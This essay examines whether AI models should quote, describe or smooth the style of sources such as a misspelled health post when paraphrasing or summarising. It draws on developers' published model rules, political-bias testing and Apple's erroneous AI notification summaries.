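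The imitation has the right tone, but the model chose its slang. It contains no spelling mistakes, and adding one to match "stoped" would invent evidence about the writer. Readers could also mistake the imitation for a quotation. It therefore suits fiction or translation better than factual answers.

The neutral paraphrase is the shortest and probably the easiest to read, but its "one person" could be a stranger on a forum, a patient in a newspaper interview or a case in a medical journal.

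Readers can answer that question from the description, which adds only five words. It still omits the claim about the doctor, which the model could restore by adding that the post begins "MY DOCTOR WONT TELL YOU THIS!!"

The Google Overviews that Xu and colleagues studied contained about 13 claims each and typically cited eight pages. Adding a five-word description of the source to every claim would lengthen such an answer by about 65 words, while describing each page once would add about 40.

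### Reasons to keep or describe the style

If readers can see or learn what a source was like, they can judge it for themselves. A model lacks information about what each reader knows, and somebody who has seen "my doctor won't tell you this" in dozens of supplement advertisements will recognise it immediately. But appearances mislead many people, including the students who preferred the breakaway paediatricians' website. This is a stronger argument against quoting a source than against describing it, because readers who are told that a post is anonymous don't have to infer anything from its spelling.

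Quotation and description also stop a model from lending its own authority to a claim, because they show that somebody else is making it. The model is still responsible for including the claim, since someone who asks for medical advice will probably assume that anything in the answer is there for a good reason. If the model has grounds to think a claim is false, it should leave the claim out or correct it, rather than merely attribute it.

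A complete quotation also preserves any uncertainty in the original. *From 'May' to 'Is'* gives the example of a radiology report that listed a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding. A model's paraphrase simply attributed the finding to the disease, which could lead a doctor to treat the wrong condition. Telling the model to preserve the source's level of certainty makes such changes less common but doesn't prevent them all. *From 'May' to 'Is'* suggests using a second program to compare each rewrite with its source and reject any that changed the level of certainty.

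But the beetroot post contains no uncertainty to preserve, because its writer is completely confident. Any doubt has to come from the reader. Quotation therefore protects the hedges of careful writers, but describing the style is more useful when a careless writer may not have hedged at all.

### Reasons to smooth the style

Smoothing can protect honest people who write badly, since misspellings lower trust even when they don't reflect how careful the writer is about facts. In the 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, Miranda Fricker calls one form of this unfairness testimonial injustice, which she defines as giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice. Her main example is the trial in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a black man falsely accused of rape, despite strong evidence that he is telling the truth.

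Doubting a misspelled post isn't always testimonial injustice, because Fricker doesn't count innocent mistakes. A reader who has often found careless posts to be wrong may doubt another one without prejudice. But a reader who assumes that people with little schooling can't describe their own health is prejudiced, and may use bad spelling to decide whom to disbelieve. Smoothing hides the bad spelling, so that reader treats the writer more fairly.

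Fricker's remedy is for listeners to notice their prejudices and correct for them, but readers can't practise this if a model hides everything that might trigger those prejudices. Her remedy does little for a writer who needs people to believe them now. A more practical problem is that smoothing helps dishonest writers as much as honest ones. It also removes the writer's own words, which someone who already struggles to be heard may want to keep.

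A description can be unfair too. Describing the source as "an anonymous forum user, giving no evidence" could make a patient's careful account of a side effect sound worthless. A fairer description would include facts in the writer's favour, for example that the account is first-hand or gives dates and doses.

Plain language helps readers as well as writers, since simple summaries improved understanding in Markowitz's experiment. But readers may then feel less need to consult an expert. A model can simplify the claim and still describe where it came from, as the fourth version of the beetroot post does.

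The case for smoothing emotive wording is more mixed. Capitals and insults can make a minor dispute sound like an emergency, and a neutral version lets readers consider the claim calmly. But the writer's anger may be important information. If a patient writes furiously about a hospital, a summary that mentions only "concerns about care" understates the complaint. The model could instead write that the patient is angry and describe what happened, without repeating the insults.

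### Is a description already a judgement?

A model has to use judgement when it describes a source, and it could be unfair or wrong. For example, it might call the American College of Pediatricians "a conservative splinter group" and the American Academy of Pediatrics "the leading professional body". Both descriptions have some basis, but they steer readers towards trusting one side before they have seen either argument.

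AI companies already face accusations of political bias over rules meant to be neutral. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the character traits the company uses in training, including respect for traditional values and institutions. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* treats this as evidence that the company was adapting Claude to current political demands in the United States. The evidence is thin, because the full trait puts traditional values "alongside more progressive viewpoints", and Anthropic had trained models on such traits since early 2024. Still, Anthropic concedes that political bias has no agreed definition, so a company can't prove that its descriptions are free of it.

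A model can avoid much of the problem by stating facts that anyone could check, such as who wrote a source, where and when they published it, and what evidence they gave. For example, the two groups' membership figures and the date the College split from the Academy are more useful than the label "splinter group", and the College would have little reason to object to them.

By this standard, "giving no evidence" describes the beetroot post poorly, because the writer's own experience is evidence, although weak. "Giving no blood pressure readings" is two words longer, but readers can check it against the post.

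Checkable facts can still create a slant if the model is selective about them. It might give the College's membership but not the Academy's, or call forum posts anonymous without mentioning that a hospital's page has no named author. Giving the same few kinds of facts for every source would make this harder. The model may also get facts wrong, as AI search tools often did when the Tow Center asked them to identify articles, but a wrong date is easier to correct than an unfair adjective.

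Developers could also test descriptions for political bias by adapting a method that Anthropic used on six models. Anthropic gave the models 1,350 pairs of requests on political topics, with each pair written from opposing viewpoints, and used another model to judge whether the two responses were equally helpful and thorough. Scores ranged from 66% for Meta's Llama 4 to 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers could instead write pairs of posts with the same kind of author, venue and evidence but opposite politics, then check whether the model describes them alike.

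Each pair of sources in such a test would differ only in its politics, so the test would not require equal treatment for sources of unequal quality. Someone would still have to decide whether two descriptions were equally fair, and people don't always agree about that. In a similar comparison, Anthropic found that human judges agreed 85% of the time.

### What the user asked for

A model should tidy the beetroot post if the person who wrote it asks. The result might be "My doctor won't tell you this! I stopped my blood pressure medication after two weeks of beetroot, and I've never felt better." Readers lose some style cues, as they would if the writer had used a spellchecker, but the claims and the confidence are still the writer's. Describing the post instead would make no sense. The model can usefully warn the writer, outside the edited text, that stopping blood pressure tablets without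 medical advice can be dangerous.

A translation needs to keep more of the original style, because its readers usually can't consult the source. A translator can often replace slang with slang in the new language and can usually keep exclamation marks, but capitals have no equivalent in Arabic or Chinese script. A misspelling such as "stoped" is a problem in any language, because translating it with a correctly spelled word hides the mistake, and misspelling the new word adds an error that wasn't in the source. If the mistake matters, the translator can only add a note that the original contains a spelling error.

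When someone asks for a summary of a document they have named, they often know who wrote it, so repeating this wastes words. But they may not know how cautious or angry the document's tone is, or that its main claim depends on one person's story, so the summary should include these points.

A description is most useful when someone asks a question and the model finds the sources itself, because the reader has seen neither the pages nor the list they came from. The word "joke" would have helped readers of the pizza sauce answer far more than a link. A neutral paraphrase without a description is the shortest of the four versions, but it is the riskiest in this situation.

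### What developers' published rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document about how the company wants its models to behave, tells models to change only what the user asks for when transforming a text, for instance by translating or reformatting it. Its example is a piece of computer code that contains a bug. If a user in a chat asks only for annotations, the model should add them, leave the bug in place and point it out. If another program will use the output directly, the model should also leave the bug, but not mention it.

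By analogy, a model that tidies the beetroot post may correct "stoped" but should not add that beetroot lowers blood pressure. Tsirtsis and colleagues found apparent changes of opinion in GPT-5.6 Luna's rewrites, and these would also break this rule.

Under the general rule on uncertainty, models should express uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, especially if a mistake could cause serious harm. The rule mostly covers how sure a model is of its own answer. A model can be certain that a post makes a claim without knowing whether the claim is true, and the rule doesn't distinguish between confidence in the summary and confidence in the claim.

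In one example that does deal with sources, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. A good answer mentions reports that suggest a reason and adds that neither company has confirmed it. OpenAI counts stating the reason as a fact as a violation. An answer that turned the beetroot story into "beetroot can replace blood pressure tablets" would make the same mistake, and the consequences could be worse.

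On sensitive topics, OpenAI wants models to avoid subjective terms unless they are quoting someone or citing a specific source. It also wants them to give each view space in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. These rules favour neutral prose but let a model quote a source's loaded words. Users and developers can override the rules.

These rules come from the version of 27 October 2025, and OpenAI has updated the document twice since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits. The notes mention no change to the rule on transforming text, but they also refer to small edits without listing them.

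Anthropic announced a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The announcement lists honesty among the ethical aims, which generally take priority over helpfulness when the two conflict. Under this order, honesty would generally come first if a user asked Claude to smooth a source's style in a way that would deceive readers. The order doesn't establish how much of a source's style an honest paraphrase has to preserve.

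Anthropic's constitution relies mainly on explanations rather than fixed rules, because the company wants models to apply broad principles to new situations. It acknowledges that specific rules can be more predictable and easier to test. For example, anyone could check whether a model had followed a rule to name each source's author and venue.

When Claude discusses political topics on Anthropic's own platforms, Anthropic wants it to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones where possible and generally to avoid unsolicited judgement. If Claude did this when summarising a partisan article, it might replace "victims of state theft" with "opponents of the tax", which would hide how partisan the article was. Claude could show the article's partisanship without endorsing the phrase by adding that the article calls the tax theft.

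Models may not always follow the published rules. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 document that its products did not yet fully reflect the rules, and Anthropic warns of a similar gap between its intentions and Claude's behaviour.

### Apple's italic summaries

Apple tried to mark AI rewriting with typography. Its iPhones could condense several notifications into a short AI summary. In December 2024, one of these summaries, which appeared as news from the BBC, falsely reported that Luigi Mangione, a murder suspect, had shot himself. The BBC had published no such story. Willison (2024) describes another summary, which turned a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested".

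The BBC complained, and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to drop AI news summaries, according to Cult of Mac. In January 2025, Apple released a test version of iOS 18.3 that switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps until a later update. Summaries for other apps stayed but now appeared in italics.

9to5Mac welcomed the italics as a way to distinguish AI summaries from ordinary notifications at a glance. heise online's *iOS 18.3* objected that users can't tell from italics alone that a summary may contain errors. In Fogg's terms, italics may be prominent, but they affect credibility only if readers interpret them correctly. Their meaning isn't obvious, because people already use italics for book titles, foreign words and emphasis. Apple also kept an icon beside the summaries, which may have helped users who recognised it.

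Italics take up no extra space, which matters on a lock screen. But like an AI label, they mark every summary the same way whether it is accurate or not, and they disappear when someone copies the words as plain text.

The BBC case is the reverse of the beetroot case, because the source was reliable and the rewrite was wrong. The broadcaster's name made a false claim more believable. Describing the source would not have helped, because the attribution to the BBC was itself false. Showing readers the original headline would have exposed the error immediately. Quotation is therefore the safest choice for text as short as a headline, where a summary saves few words and can easily change the meaning.

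### Which versions researchers have tested on readers

Several experiments have compared original texts with neutral rewrites. Chen and Shu's ten evaluators spotted fewer false stories after a calm rewrite, while Khatiwada and colleagues found no reliable effect of a neutral tone on trust. In both of these experiments, people read the original on its own. Readers might find it more credible when an AI answer quotes it, because the model seems to have chosen to include it.

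Dash and colleagues came closest to testing a paraphrase in the same register, but they compared their informal paraphrases with identical copies rather than with neutral versions.

Evidence on descriptions is less direct, because earlier experiments put publishers' names and credibility badges beside a claim, where readers could overlook them. A description at the start of a sentence is harder to skip, and because it comes before the claim, it may also make a sleeper effect less likely.

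In König and Jucks's experiment, knowing whether the author was a scientist or a lobbyist made little difference to how credible readers found his information. A short description of a source may have just as little effect, even on readers who notice it. The effect on readers of the instructions for preserving certainty is also unclear, because *From 'May' to 'Is'* measured how they changed the wording of rewrites, not what readers believed afterwards.

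None of these experiments compared all four versions of the same text. A direct test would need eight conditions, with each version applied to both true and false claims.
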